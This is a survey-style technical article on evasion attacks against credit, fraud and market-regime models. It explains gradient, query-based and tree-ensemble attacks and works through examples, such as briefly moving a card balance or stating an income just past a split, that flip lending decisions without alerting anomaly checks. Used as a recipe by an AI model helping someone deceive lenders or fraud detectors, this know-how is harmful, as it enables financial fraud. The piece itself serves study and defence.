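# Evasion attacks on machine-learning models in finance: how small input changes flip confident outputs without triggering anomaly detectors

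## Credit, fraud and market-regime models, and what it means to evade them

An evasion attack is a deliberate change to the input of a trained machine-learning model that makes the model give the output the attacker wants. Lenders, card issuers and fund managers use such models to decide who gets a loan, which payments to stop and how much risk to carry, so outsiders often stand to gain or lose money depending on the output. Researchers first studied evasion in spam filters, then in image recognition, and over roughly the last ten years in finance. Much of the concern in finance is that a small change to the input can produce a confident wrong output without triggering the checks meant to catch odd inputs. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a fraud detector that lets a fraudulent payment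 through once the amount goes from 100 to 101 euros. How often real models behave this way is an empirical question, and there is no reason to expect the same answer for loans, card payments and markets.

### Inputs, scores and decisions

A credit-scoring model takes in a loan application, which might list an income of 48,000 dollars, a requested loan of 12,000 over 36 months, two open credit cards with 90 per cent of the limit in use, and no missed payments. Each entry is a feature. The model uses the features to compute a score, here an estimated default probability of 0.22. The lender declines anyone above a set threshold, say 0.20. Internally, the model usually represents the score as a logit, ln(p/(1−p)), which is −1.27 for a probability of 0.22 and −1.39 for 0.20.

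A fraud model does the same for a card payment. Its features include the amount, the type of merchant, the country, the hour and summaries of the customer's recent card use. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, call these summaries aggregated features and point out that they depend on the past use of the account, which limits what a thief can do. The output is a fraud score, and the bank approves, holds or blocks the payment. Accuracy is a poor measure of a fraud model because fraud is rare. In one public card dataset, 0.17 per cent of payments are fraudulent, so a model that approved everything would be right 99.83 per cent of the time.

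Gradient-boosted ensembles of decision trees are still the standard choice for both tasks. Each tree sorts records by simple cut-offs (income above or below 40,000, say) and adds a small amount to the logit, and each new tree is trained on the errors left by the earlier ones. Such models cope well with columns that mix amounts, counts and categories. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for attacks on fraud and credit models, includes them because they remain common in production, and notes that deep networks do not consistently beat them on tables. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) reports that two newer pretrained models for tabular data found a smaller share of the positive cases than boosted trees did on data from the American loan platform Lending Club. Tree outputs move in steps, which matters for evasion because a change in income that crosses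 no cut-off has no effect, while a slightly larger one may shift the score abruptly.

A regime classifier labels the state of the market, for example as calm or stressed, usually with a probability. Its input might be the last 60 daily returns of a share index and a government bond, or the covariance matrix of those returns. A fund may cut its holdings when the label changes. Because the input is market data rather than a form someone fills in, an attacker would have to move a market price or tamper with the data on its way to the model.

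A basis point is one hundredth of one per cent, so a share that goes from 100.00 to 100.01 has gained one basis point. A covariance matrix is a table of the variances of asset returns and of how each pair of assets moves together. Suppose two bank shares each have a daily standard deviation of 1 per cent, and the correlation between them is 0.9. A portfolio with equal amounts of both has large swings because the shares tend to rise and fall together, while one that holds one share and bets an equal amount against the other has small swings because most of the movement cancels. These two combinations are the principal directions of the matrix, and an eigenvalue is the variance along one of them. With holdings scaled so that their squares add up to one, the eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1 times the variance of a single share, which correspond to daily standard deviations of about 138 and 32 basis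 points.

### What counts as evasion

Let x be the original record, x′ the altered one and f the trained model. The perturbation is the difference x′ − x, and the budget is the largest perturbation size that the attack or the test allows. An attack succeeds when the perturbation stays within the budget and flips the model's decision from f(x), which the attacker doesn't want, to f(x′), which the attacker does.

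This is still too wide, because it includes a borrower who pays off a debt to get a loan. The formal definition in Dyrmishi and colleagues is narrower. It requires f(x′) to differ from the true class, meaning that the model must be wrong about the altered record. In lending, nobody knows the true class on the day of the decision, because the borrower has not yet repaid or defaulted. In practice, then, the alteration must improve the score by more than it improves the borrower's real chance of repaying.

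Evasion targets a model that is already trained, unlike poisoning, which corrupts the training data. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, cites an experiment on insurance claims in which flipping 5 per cent of the training labels cut the share of frauds detected from 88 to 47 per cent. But poisoning is hard to carry out against a payment system. Lunghi and colleagues argue that outsiders generally cannot reach the training set, and that even many fraudsters working in parallel would struggle to inject enough transactions to matter among the huge number processed every day. Evasion can also lead to poisoning if a firm keeps retraining its model on incoming records, since an altered payment that escapes detection may later become training data.

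Fraud counts as evasion when the fraudster shapes the input to get past the detector, which most fraudsters don't do. A thief who buys a television with a stolen card number is committing ordinary fraud, but if he chooses the amount because he expects a larger one to trip the detector, he is also attempting evasion. Evasion doesn't require a sophisticated method. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, describes a commercial detector of phishing pages. Researchers identified 100 adversarial samples among 4,600 that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring images, without any optimisation.

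Gaming is hard to distinguish from real improvement because the difference depends on what causes people to repay. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define gaming as changing only the prediction, and improvement as changing the outcome too. For a person with features x, they measure improvement as her expected outcome after adapting to the decision rule minus her expected outcome without adapting. Paying off a debt frees monthly income and so plausibly raises the chance of repayment, whereas renting a tradeline (paying to appear on a stranger's well-kept credit account) does not. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, gathered rough figures from regulators, lenders and the press: manipulation of this sort adds some 7 to 45 points to a credit score, and genuine improvement 45 to 85, at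 a somewhat higher cost. Miller and colleagues prove that anyone who designs a rule to reward improvement must solve a non-trivial causal inference problem, and an auditor trying to tell gamers from improvers faces much the same difficulty.

Counterfactual explanations come closest of all to evasion. Such an explanation tells a rejected applicant what would have had to be different for the model to accept her. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, shows that explainers and attackers can solve the same problem, which is to find the x′ that minimises

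d(x, x′) + λ · d′(f(x′), y*).

The first term measures how far the new record is from the old one, the second measures how far the model's output is from the desired output y*, and λ balances the two. In Freiesleben's loan example, the explanation is that the applicant would have received the loan with a salary 5,000 a year higher and one fewer outstanding loan. The attack is to declare two more pets than the applicant has. In his account, an attack must produce a misclassification, while an explanation must stay as close as possible to the original record, a requirement that is looser for attacks. *FOCUS* (2019), a method for explaining tree ensembles, adds a difference of intent, to fool or to explain. But the formula does not include intent, and *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions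 under which popular explanation and attack methods are equivalent. A lender that explains its refusals may therefore be showing attackers how to evade its model, a risk that Freiesleben acknowledges.

### A balance moved for one day

An applicant might owe $4,500 on a card with a $5,000 limit. Just before applying, she could move $4,000 of the debt somewhere her credit file does not cover, then move it back a day later. If the file records her balance in between, it shows 10 per cent of the limit in use instead of 90.

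Every entry in the file is true, but she acted on purpose, the model was already trained, and she got the score she wanted while owing exactly as much as before. Her chance of repaying has not changed, so this is gaming in the sense of Miller and colleagues and an evasion attack under the definition. Evasion does not require a false statement, so checking documents will not rule it out. Calling this evasion does not settle whether she did anything wrong. Miller and colleagues cite an argument that gaming can be a legitimate way for people to exercise control over a rule used to judge them.

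If the applicant permanently moves her balance to a card with a lower interest rate, the change is partly gaming and partly a real improvement, because her lower payments reduce her risk somewhat. If her estimated probability of default drops from 0.22 to 0.15 while the true probability drops from 0.22 to 0.21, one of the seven percentage points is real improvement and the other six are gaming.

Whether the one-day move works depends on the model's features. According to Experian's *What Is Trended Data in Credit Scores?*, most versions of FICO and VantageScore, the two main families of American credit score, ignore trends in a borrower's file, but FICO Score 10 T and VantageScore 4.0 use the previous 24 months of data. VantageScore's *Did You Know:The value of trended credit data* (2017) explains that the credit bureaus now keep two years of monthly balances, limits and payments, which earlier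 reports did not show. If a borrower uses 90 per cent of the limit for 23 months and 10 per cent for one, average use is still about 87 per cent. A longer record therefore blunts a one-day change, though the real formulas are proprietary and need not use a plain average.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's inner workings, including its parameters. Few outsiders know this much, but Vassilev and colleagues give the main reason to study such attacks, which is that they test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this knowledge and typically has only query access: he can submit inputs and observe the scores or only the decisions. He may also train a surrogate model to stand in for the target, attack the surrogate, and hope that the altered record fools the target too. Biggio and Roli (2017) observe in *Wild Patterns*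 that even a black-box attacker always knows what task the classifier performs and has some idea of which features matter. Any loan applicant, for example, can guess that income does. Querying is riskier in finance than in a laboratory, though, because a bank may block a card after a few suspicious payments.

### From spam to credit files

Research on evasion attacks began outside finance. Biggio and Roli date the first work to 2004, when two groups showed that a few well-chosen changes to the text of a spam email could get it past a linear filter while leaving the message readable. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), which first appeared in 2013, gave a general gradient-based method for testing classifiers such as support vector machines and neural networks. At about the same time, other researchers found that changes invisible to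 a person could make deep networks mislabel images, and the field then grew quickly.

In an early financial case from 2016, Alfeld and co-workers altered some of the recent values that a forecasting model takes as input. On natural-gas prices, a limit on total changes of as little as 10 per cent still allowed marked spikes or dips in the forecast. This is evasion under the usual definition because the forecasting model was fixed in advance, although Zeng and colleagues list it as poisoning in their Wall Street survey. For tabular data in general, Dyrmishi and colleagues found the earliest attack in 2018, against network-intrusion detectors, the first general treatment in 2019, and a peak in publications in 2021. Only five of the 53 papers they reviewed dealt with finance. Work specific to finance has since picked up. The Wall Street survey and FraudBench appeared in 2026, as did *Adversarial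 Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, in which Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues tested four attacks confined to the fields that a loan applicant can change.

### The claim in four premises

The Wall Street survey warns that, under realistic constraints, manipulated inputs can cause wrong decisions "without triggering immediate anomalies". This claim has four premises.

1. The attacker can alter some of the model's inputs.
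2. A small alteration carries the score across the threshold.
3. The new score is confident, which is to say well past the threshold on the wrong side.
4. The anomaly screens, meaning any checks that flag inputs unlike past data, do not react.

An altered input can cross the decision threshold without receiving a confident score. An attacker must shift the logit by 0.18 to lower the applicant's default probability from 0.22 to 0.19, just inside the lender's limit. Lowering it to 0.05 takes a shift of 1.68, about nine times as large. All four premises must also hold for the same altered record, and they conflict because a more confident score generally takes a larger change, which is easier for the screens to detect.

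## How a small change can flip a confident score

Whether a small change to the input can move a score far past the decision threshold depends on how the model combines its features and how "small" is defined. The same change can be small by one measure and large by another, and published experiments don't all use the same measure.

### Measuring the change

Suppose an applicant overstates her income by 0.3 standardised units and asks for a loan 0.4 units smaller. A standardised unit is one standard deviation of a feature in the training data. The perturbation has two non-zero entries, 0.3 and −0.4, and there are four common ways to state its size:

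- L∞, the largest single change: 0.4
- L2, the straight-line distance between the two records: √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5
- L1, the sum of the absolute changes: 0.7
- L0, the number of fields changed: 2

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) explain in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* that a limit on L0 encourages an attacker to make a few changes of any size, while a limit on L∞ encourages small changes spread evenly over many features.

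Budgets that use different distance measures are hard to compare. *FraudBench* (Zeng and colleagues) uses an L∞ budget of 0.1, while *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) uses an L2 budget of 0.5. After preprocessing, FraudBench's version of the Lending Club data has 188 columns. Moving all of them by 0.1 covers a straight-line (L2) distance of 0.1 × √188 = 1.37, nearly three times an L2 budget of 0.5 in the same units. But that L2 budget would let a single feature move by 0.5, five times what the L∞ budget allows.

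Standardised units also don't show how much money is involved. The amounts in the last column are calculated from the standard deviations that *Mitigating Model Drift* lists for the Lending Club data.

| Feature | Standard deviation | 0.1 standardised units |
|---|---|---|
| Stated annual income | $70,271 | $7,027 |
| Loan amount | $8,750 | $875 |
| Revolving credit balance | $22,437 | $2,244 |
| FICO score | 31.8 points | 3.2 points |
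| Accounts opened in the past 24 months | 3.19 | 0.3 |

An applicant who earns $48,000 would overstate her income by 15 per cent if she added $7,027, and many loan officers would not consider that a small change. The change of 0.3 accounts is impossible because accounts come in whole numbers.

The income figure is so high because a few borrowers reported enormous incomes. According to *Mitigating Model Drift in Developing Economies Using Synthetic Data and Outliers* (2025), the median is $65,000 and the middle half of borrowers earn between $45,760 and $90,000, but the maximum is almost $11 million. If incomes followed a bell curve with the same middle half, the standard deviation would be about $32,800, and 0.1 units would be $3,280. The extreme incomes therefore more than double the change an attacker is allowed to make. If the analyst had instead rescaled each feature to run from 0 to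 1, as is common with images, a change of 0.1 in income would be $1.1 million. FraudBench standardises its own subsample, so its dollar amounts will differ from those in the table.

A budget in money would be closer to what an attacker cares about. Stating a higher income costs nothing at the time, though a document check may expose it. Asking for $875 less means giving up $875 of credit. Kantchelian and colleagues account for such differences by giving each feature its own cost and adding up the costs of the features that change. Zeng and colleagues describe their budget of 0.1 as a stress test and leave monetary budgets to future work.

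A small measured change can also be a large change in meaning. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of an applicant who goes from employed to unemployed. L0, the number of fields changed, is only 1, but the applicant has become a much worse risk and a lender would be right to refuse her.

### Many small shifts in one direction

The simplest case is a logistic regression, which computes the logit as a weighted sum of the features:

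z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b.

If the attacker adds δᵢ to each feature xᵢ, the logit changes by w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ. Under an L∞ budget e, each δᵢ lies between −e and e, so feature i can lower the logit by at most e|wᵢ|. An attacker who wants the lowest possible default score moves every feature by the full e in whichever direction lowers the logit. The total shift is

e(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this argument to explain why image classifiers are so easy to fool. If the average weight stays the same, the shift in the logit grows in proportion to the number of features, even though no single feature changes by more than e.

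Random changes of the same size do far less. If a coin toss decides the sign of each δᵢ, the shifts cancel on average. Their variances add up, so the typical size of the total is

e√(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²).

Suppose a model has 188 features, each with a weight of 0.2 in absolute value, and an attacker can change each feature by up to 0.1. Choosing the direction of every change to lower the score shifts the logit by 0.1 × 188 × 0.2 = 3.76. Choosing each direction by coin toss typically shifts it by only 0.1 × 0.2 × √188 = 0.27. For an application with a logit of +2.0, or a default probability of 0.88, the aimed attack lowers the logit to −1.76 and the probability to 0.15, so a lender with a threshold of 0.20 would approve the loan. A typical random change leaves the probability between 0.85 and 0.91. For random changes to lower the logit even to zero, at least 144 of the 188 would have to favour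 the applicant, and the chance of that is less than one in a hundred billion.

A bank that tests its model by adding random noise to old applications could therefore find the model very stable even if it is vulnerable to a deliberately chosen change of the same size. Training on noisy data doesn't help much. Goodfellow and colleagues report that an image network misclassified 89.4 per cent of attacked digits after ordinary training, and 86.2 per cent after training with random changes of plus or minus e to every pixel.

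The gap between aimed and random shifts is widest when the weights are equal, at a factor of √n, or 13.7 for 188 features. If one feature had all the weight, the two shifts would be the same size. A model with a few heavy weights isn't necessarily safer, though, because an attacker may be able to change one important feature a lot. In a test on handwritten digits, Kantchelian and colleagues found that a logistic regression trained to favour a few large weights was considerably easier to evade than one trained to spread the weights out.

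The figure of 3.76 also depends on all 188 features moving freely, which real records do not allow. The Lending Club data has 63 raw fields. Preprocessing expands them to 188 columns by splitting each category, such as the purpose of the loan, into several yes-or-no columns, which can only be 0 or 1 and so can't move by 0.1. If the splitting accounts for the whole increase, at least 126 columns are of this kind. Moving the other 62 by 0.1 each would lower the logit by only 1.24, to 0.76. The default probability would then be 0.68, and the lender would still decline, even if the applicant could change all 62.

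### Attacks that follow the gradient

In a neural network, the effect of a feature varies from record to record, so there is no fixed list of weights to read off. But anyone with access to the network can compute the gradient, which gives the slope of the output with respect to each input at a particular record. Goodfellow and colleagues turned this into the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which has three steps:

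1. Compute the loss L, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the record's present label y.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every feature.
3. Move each feature by e in the direction that raises the loss.

The formula is x′ = x + e · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)). For a logistic regression, this is exactly the aimed attack derived above, and no other perturbation within the L∞ budget increases the loss more. Goodfellow and colleagues used it on a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and raised the error rate from 1.6 to 99 per cent. Their budget was 0.25 on a scale from 0 (no ink) to 1 (full ink), so the changes are clearly visible, but people can still read the digits.

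Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they too behave almost linearly around each input. Later evidence counts against taking this literally. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an ordinary input and its FGSM version lay on different linear pieces of the network's function, and that the function bent more often along the path between them than along a random one. The theory also doesn't explain why Kantchelian and colleagues found boosted trees, which are extremely non-linear, easier to evade than a neural network. The linear argument shows that many small shifts are enough to flip a model, but models can be fragile for other reasons too.

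One long step can overshoot if the slope changes along the way, so projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several short steps. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the standard test for image networks. The method starts at the original record or at a random point within the budget, computes the gradient, and moves every feature a short distance in the direction that raises the loss. If a feature is now more than e from its original value, the projection step moves it back to that limit. The attack then repeats from the new point.

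With a budget of 0.10 and steps of 0.04, a feature whose slope keeps its sign moves to 0.04, then 0.08, then 0.12, which the projection cuts back to 0.10. If the slope reverses after the second step, the feature moves back to 0.04. FGSM would move it straight to 0.10, past the point where it does the most damage.

PGD can stop at a local maximum of the loss, so Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point mattered. They ran the attack on five images, using 100,000 random starts for each. The loss usually levelled off after a few steps, and the final losses for each image were close together, with no extreme outliers. They concluded that other gradient attacks were unlikely to do much better, although they could not rule out rare points with a much higher loss.

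Results on loan data show that gradient attacks alone can make a model look more robust than it is. Simonetto and colleagues adapted PGD to tabular data by adding a penalty for broken data rules and leaving fixed features untouched. They tested it on Lending Club applications that a model ought to reject. One network, TabTransformer, classified 70.6 per cent of them correctly before the attack and 58.4 per cent afterwards, which suggests fair resistance. But a slower evolutionary search with the same budget reduced the figure to 15.0 per cent. On another network, the gradient attack alone cut accuracy from 68.1 to 1.9 per cent. When a gradient attack fails, the model may be robust, or the attack may have got stuck.

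### Attacks that use only the output

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) proposes a random search for a black-box attacker who can observe the scores. The attack begins with a random pattern of changes of plus or minus e. In each round, it picks a random group of features, gives their changes new signs, submits the record and keeps the new signs only if the score moves in the attacker's favor. The groups get smaller over time, and the attack stops at the first flip.

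Square Attack gets its name from image recognition, where each group of features it changes is a square patch of pixels. The columns of a loan table have no natural neighbours, so squares aren't useful there, but random search works without them. The changes stay at plus or minus e because, as Andriushchenko and colleagues observed, successful L∞ perturbations usually use the full budget on every feature. The best attack on a linear model always uses the full budget.

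The logistic regression with 188 features is simple enough that an attacker who can see its scores can find the best attack with 189 queries. One query is for the original record, and each of the others raises one feature to see whether the score rises or falls. This takes almost no time on a laptop, but a lender would probably notice 189 nearly identical applications.

Some systems return only a decision. This is harder to work with, because a record well inside the declined region gets the same answer as all its neighbours. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, get round this by working at the boundary, where a tiny change can alter the answer. In the case of a loan, their method would go as follows:

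1. Take any record that the model approves, however different it is from the applicant's own. Test the midpoint between the two records, keep the half in which the decision changes, and repeat. Ten rounds narrow the gap to about a thousandth of its original length.
2. Submit many tiny random variations of the record now at the boundary. Average their directions, counting approved ones as positive and declined ones as negative. The result approximates the direction in which the score improves fastest.
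3. Take a step in that direction, shortening it if necessary so that the model still approves the record. Then search back towards the applicant's own record, as in step 1, until the boundary is reached.

Repeating steps 2 and 3 brings the approved record closer to the original. This takes many queries, and Chen and colleagues point out that an operator may limit the number of queries or treat a burst of similar ones as fraud. At the time, Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests a minute, which no card issuer would accept from one customer.

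### Searching the splits of a tree ensemble

Gradient attacks do not work directly on boosted trees, because the gradient is zero between cut-offs and so doesn't indicate which way to change the input. Zeng and colleagues therefore don't count gradient results on XGBoost, a popular boosted-tree program, as evidence of robustness.

In FraudBench, the query attacks left XGBoost ranking Lending Club loans no better than chance. FraudBench measures performance by PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which shows how well a model ranks positive cases above the rest. A fifth of the loans are positive cases, so random ranking would score about 0.20. XGBoost scored 0.179 under Square Attack and 0.185 in a single run of HopSkipJump. However, only about a quarter of the records from Square Attack obeyed the data rules, and the attack could alter fields that no borrower controls.

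Trees can produce a large jump in the score. For example, suppose a model adds up the outputs of three trees to get the logit of default, and an applicant has an income of $48,000, wants to borrow $12,000 and uses 90 per cent of her card limit. All three trees split on income at $50,000.

| Tree | Path for this applicant | Output at $48,000 | Output at $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income only | +0.7 | −0.6 |
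| 2 | Loan above $10,000, then income | +0.5 | −0.4 |
| 3 | Card use above 80 per cent, then income | +0.3 | −0.6 |
| Total | | +1.5 | −1.6 |

Stating an income of $50,000 moves the applicant to a different leaf in every tree. Her default probability drops from 0.82 to 0.17, and the lender approves the loan. The change is $2,000, or 0.03 standardised units, less than a third of FraudBench's budget. Adding $1,999 would have left the probability at 0.82. A real ensemble may have a thousand trees with much smaller outputs and more varied cut-offs, so its jumps are usually smaller. But when many trees have the same or similar cut-offs, their outputs can still change almost at once.

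The steps that defeat gradient attacks make another kind of search possible. If the trees split on income at K different values, an attacker needs to consider only K + 1 income ranges, because the model treats all incomes within a range alike. The smallest change that reaches a new range goes just past its nearest edge. Kantchelian and colleagues translate the whole ensemble into a mixed-integer linear program, a type of optimisation problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Each split condition has a variable that records whether it is true, and constraints ensure that exactly one leaf is active in each tree. A solver then finds the smallest perturbation that flips the decision. In the worst case this problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every large instance quickly, but the solver worked on the ordinary models the researchers tested.

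They also describe a faster method, which finds the feature whose change helps most, alters it, and repeats until the decision flips. This method can miss the best combination of changes. In the example, if a fourth tree improved an applicant's score only when both her loan and her card use were lower, she might gain nothing from lowering either one alone but a lot from lowering both.

Kantchelian and colleagues took 100 images of the digits 2 and 6 that every model classified correctly, and looked for the smallest change to each image that would flip each model's answer. Boosted trees and random forests (ensembles whose trees train independently of one another) were among the most accurate models, with error rates of 0.25 and 0.20 per cent, but they were the easiest to evade on all four measures of the change's size. Loan applications differ from images, where every pixel can vary independently,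 but the experiment shows that a tree ensemble's accuracy on ordinary records is a poor guide to how much a record must change to flip its answer.

### What a confident score measures

A default probability directly measures how far a record lies from the decision boundary, in the model's own terms, although it is natural to read a value of 0.004 as near-certainty that the borrower will repay. In a logistic regression, dividing the logit by √(w₁² + … + wₙ²) gives the straight-line distance to the boundary at which the probability is 0.5. For the 188-feature model the divisor is 2.74, so a logit of +2.0, which is a default probability of 0.88, corresponds to a distance of 0.73 standardised units. Spread over all the features, that is only 0.053 units each, so a record with this score can still be very close to the boundary on every feature.

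A model can score a record confidently even when the record is unlike past data. Suppose each extra standard deviation of income lowers the default logit by 0.2. The highest income in the Lending Club table, $10,999,200, is 155 standard deviations above the mean, so it lowers the logit by 31. That outweighs everything else in the application and produces the most confident approval, even though the income looks like a typing error. Boosted trees don't extrapolate like this, but they treat all incomes above their highest cut-off alike, so their scores don't become less confident as incomes grow more extreme. Measuring how unusual a record is requires a separate calculation, such as the Mahalanobis distance, which is the record's distance from the average record, adjusted for correlations.

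A credit model learns from loans that borrowers repaid or didn't, and those labels don't distinguish honest applications from altered ones. The model therefore gives an altered record the same score as an honest record with the same entries, so the score doesn't estimate the chance of manipulation.

An attacker can also keep changing the input after crossing the boundary. In the 188-feature example, when the attacker can change every feature, the result depends on the budget as follows.

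| Budget per feature | Logit after aimed attack | Default probability | Typical random shift in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +2.00 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 0.05 | +0.12 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| 0.10 | −1.76 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| 0.15 | −3.64 | 0.026 | 0.41 |
| 0.20 | −5.52 | 0.004 | 0.55 |

This applicant needs a budget of 0.09 to get under the lender's threshold of 0.20 and 0.13 to get down to 0.05, so a confident approval requires a budget less than 50% larger than a marginal one does. By contrast, an applicant who starts at 0.22 needs about 14 times as large a shift in the logit to reach 0.05 as to reach 0.20.

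The choice of attack also affects how confident the flipped score is. Square Attack stops at the first flip, and HopSkipJump looks for the approved record closest to the original, so both tend to end just across the boundary. Their flip counts are therefore weak evidence about confidence. FGSM and PGD normally use the whole budget and can end up well past the boundary.

Most of the direct evidence on confidence comes from images. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a simple digit classifier using FGSM with a budget of 0.25, and it was wrong 99.9 per cent of the time, with an average confidence of 79.3 per cent. A deeper network was wrong less often, but its average confidence was 97.6 per cent. On small colour photographs altered with a budget of about a fifth of a standard deviation, a network misclassified 87 per cent of images and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6 per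 cent.

An attack can leave a model more confident than before. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) shows a photograph of a Samoyed that a network labelled correctly with 40.1 per cent confidence. After a perturbation of 0.03, the network labelled it an Eskimo dog with 76 per cent confidence. That is one picture, but *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) reports that three strong attacks lowered both the accuracy and the uncertainty of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on most of 16 datasets. If a credit model behaved this way, sending only the uncertain cases to a human reviewer would let many altered applications through.

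### Why calibration does not prevent this

Calibration doesn't make a confident score reliable under attack. A bank's probabilities are calibrated if, for example, about 15 per cent of the applicants with a score of 0.15 go on to default. But this holds only on average, over the kind of applications the bank used to check it, and an attacker chooses an application precisely because the model is wrong about it.

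Suppose 10,000 ordinary applicants score 0.15 and 1,500 of them default. Another 100 applicants have a correct default probability of 0.88 but have altered their records to score 0.15 as well, so the score understates their risk by a factor of almost six. About 88 of them default. This raises the default rate for the whole group from 15.0 to 15.7 per cent, which a bank could easily put down to chance or a slightly weaker economy.

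Recalibrating the model would not separate altered records from honest ones. The usual methods replace each raw score with the default rate observed at that score, so an altered record and an honest one with the same raw score still receive the same probability. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025), a study of how language models state their confidence, likewise warns that recalibration is not enough unless developers also deal with the models' vulnerability to attack.

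*Calibration Attacks* (2024) describes attacks that raise or lower a model's confidence without changing the predicted class. If a lender approves everyone with a risk score below 0.20 but charges more for higher scores, an applicant who lowers her score from 0.18 to 0.06 gets a cheaper loan, even though she would have been approved anyway. A test that counts only changed decisions would miss this attack.

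A guarantee about calibration under attack has to limit how far the score can move. *CalCErt* (2026) provides one for medical image classifiers by combining the calibration error measured on ordinary images with a bound on how much the confidence can change within an L2 (straight-line) distance. The same reasoning applies to the 188-feature model. Within an L2 budget of 0.1, an attacker can shift the logit by at most 0.27, so an application that now scores 0.15 scored no higher than 0.19 before any alteration. If the attacker can move every feature by 0.1, the original score could have been as high as 0.88.

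## Credit scoring: which changes an applicant can make

A loan applicant fills in only a few of the inputs to a credit model. The lender and the credit bureau supply the rest, and the values in the finished record must be consistent with each other. A test that ignores these limits, for example by shifting every input by a tenth of a standard deviation, counts attacks that nobody could carry out. If the tester simply discards those attacks, the test can miss others that would work.

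### Valid records and reachable ones

An altered record is feasible if it breaks no rule that a real record must obey. A feature, meaning a single field in the record, is mutable if the attacker can change it. Neither property implies the other. Suppose an applicant's credit file shows two late payments. The same record with no late payments is feasible, since many borrowers have none, but she can't produce it because the credit bureau holds that entry. Her stated income is mutable, but entering minus $5,000 makes the record infeasible, since no real record has a negative income, and the lender's software will reject it.

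Some rules tie several fields together. On a loan with equal monthly payments, the instalment follows from the amount L, the monthly interest rate r and the number of months t:

instalment = L · r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1).

At 12 per cent a year, or 1 per cent a month, a $12,000 loan over 36 months costs $398.57 a month. If the applicant asks for $875 less, the instalment falls to $369.51. A record that lists the smaller loan with the old instalment is inconsistent with that rate and term.

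The number of open accounts cannot exceed the total number of accounts, which includes closed ones. An applicant also chooses one purpose for the loan, so one of the yes-or-no columns for purpose must equal 1 and the others 0 (one-hot encoding). An attack that treats these columns as ordinary numbers may produce invalid values, such as 0.9 for debt consolidation and 0.1 for home improvement.

*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021) extends the definition of an attack to require that the altered record also satisfy every rule. To search for such records, Simonetto and colleagues turn each relation between features into a penalty, which is zero when the relation holds and grows as the record moves away from it. For open and total accounts, the penalty is max(0, open − total), so a record with 14 open accounts and 12 in total has a penalty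 of 2. For the instalment, it is the absolute difference between the recorded figure and the one the formula gives. The attack then tries to keep the penalties at zero while moving the score towards the wrong decision.

### Testing a bank's overdraft model

*Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2020) examines the problem in a working system, the overdraft model of BGL BNP Paribas, a bank in Luxembourg. When a payment would take an account below zero, the model, a random forest of 500 trees, approves the overdraft or recommends refusal. Bank staff review refusals and can overrule them. Approvals go through automatically, so no one checks a wrongly approved request before the money leaves. The model had handled more than 400,000 requests over 30 months and classified about 80 per cent of test cases correctly.

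Three standard attacks on a bank's credit-scoring model produced no altered records that obeyed the bank's rules. If those rules are ignored, an attack written for decision trees flipped the decision on 74.9 per cent of the test requests, and two gradient attacks on a surrogate neural network had success rates of 17.3 and 80.0 per cent. The researchers also tried the solver of Kantchelian and colleagues, which can in principle take such rules as extra constraints, but it found no valid record in 20 hours on a different credit dataset with half as many features.

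Ghamizi and colleagues therefore wrote a genetic algorithm, a search that breeds better candidates from earlier ones:

1. Take a request that the model rightly refuses and create 40 variants of it by setting the 16 mutable features at random. The other 30 features keep their values.
2. Grade each variant on four things: broken rules (with a weight of 1,000), the size of the overdraft (100), the model's probability for the correct decision (2) and the distance from the original request (1).
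3. Keep the better variant of each random pair, combine the survivors into new variants and change some of their values at random.
4. Repeat for 10,000 generations.

The search succeeded on 8.45 per cent of the refused requests, or about 340 of the 4,000 in the sample, and produced some 13,000 valid altered records. This is good evidence that valid attacks on a real credit model exist, but weaker evidence that small changes are enough. The search set no limit on the size of the changes, and distance from the original had the lowest of the four weights, so a successful record may differ greatly from the original request. The search also tried roughly 200,000 variants of each request and needed the model's probabilities for them. Running it on all 4,000 requests took about 24 days on the bank's own server, which is feasible for an auditor but not for a customer who sends payments one at a time.

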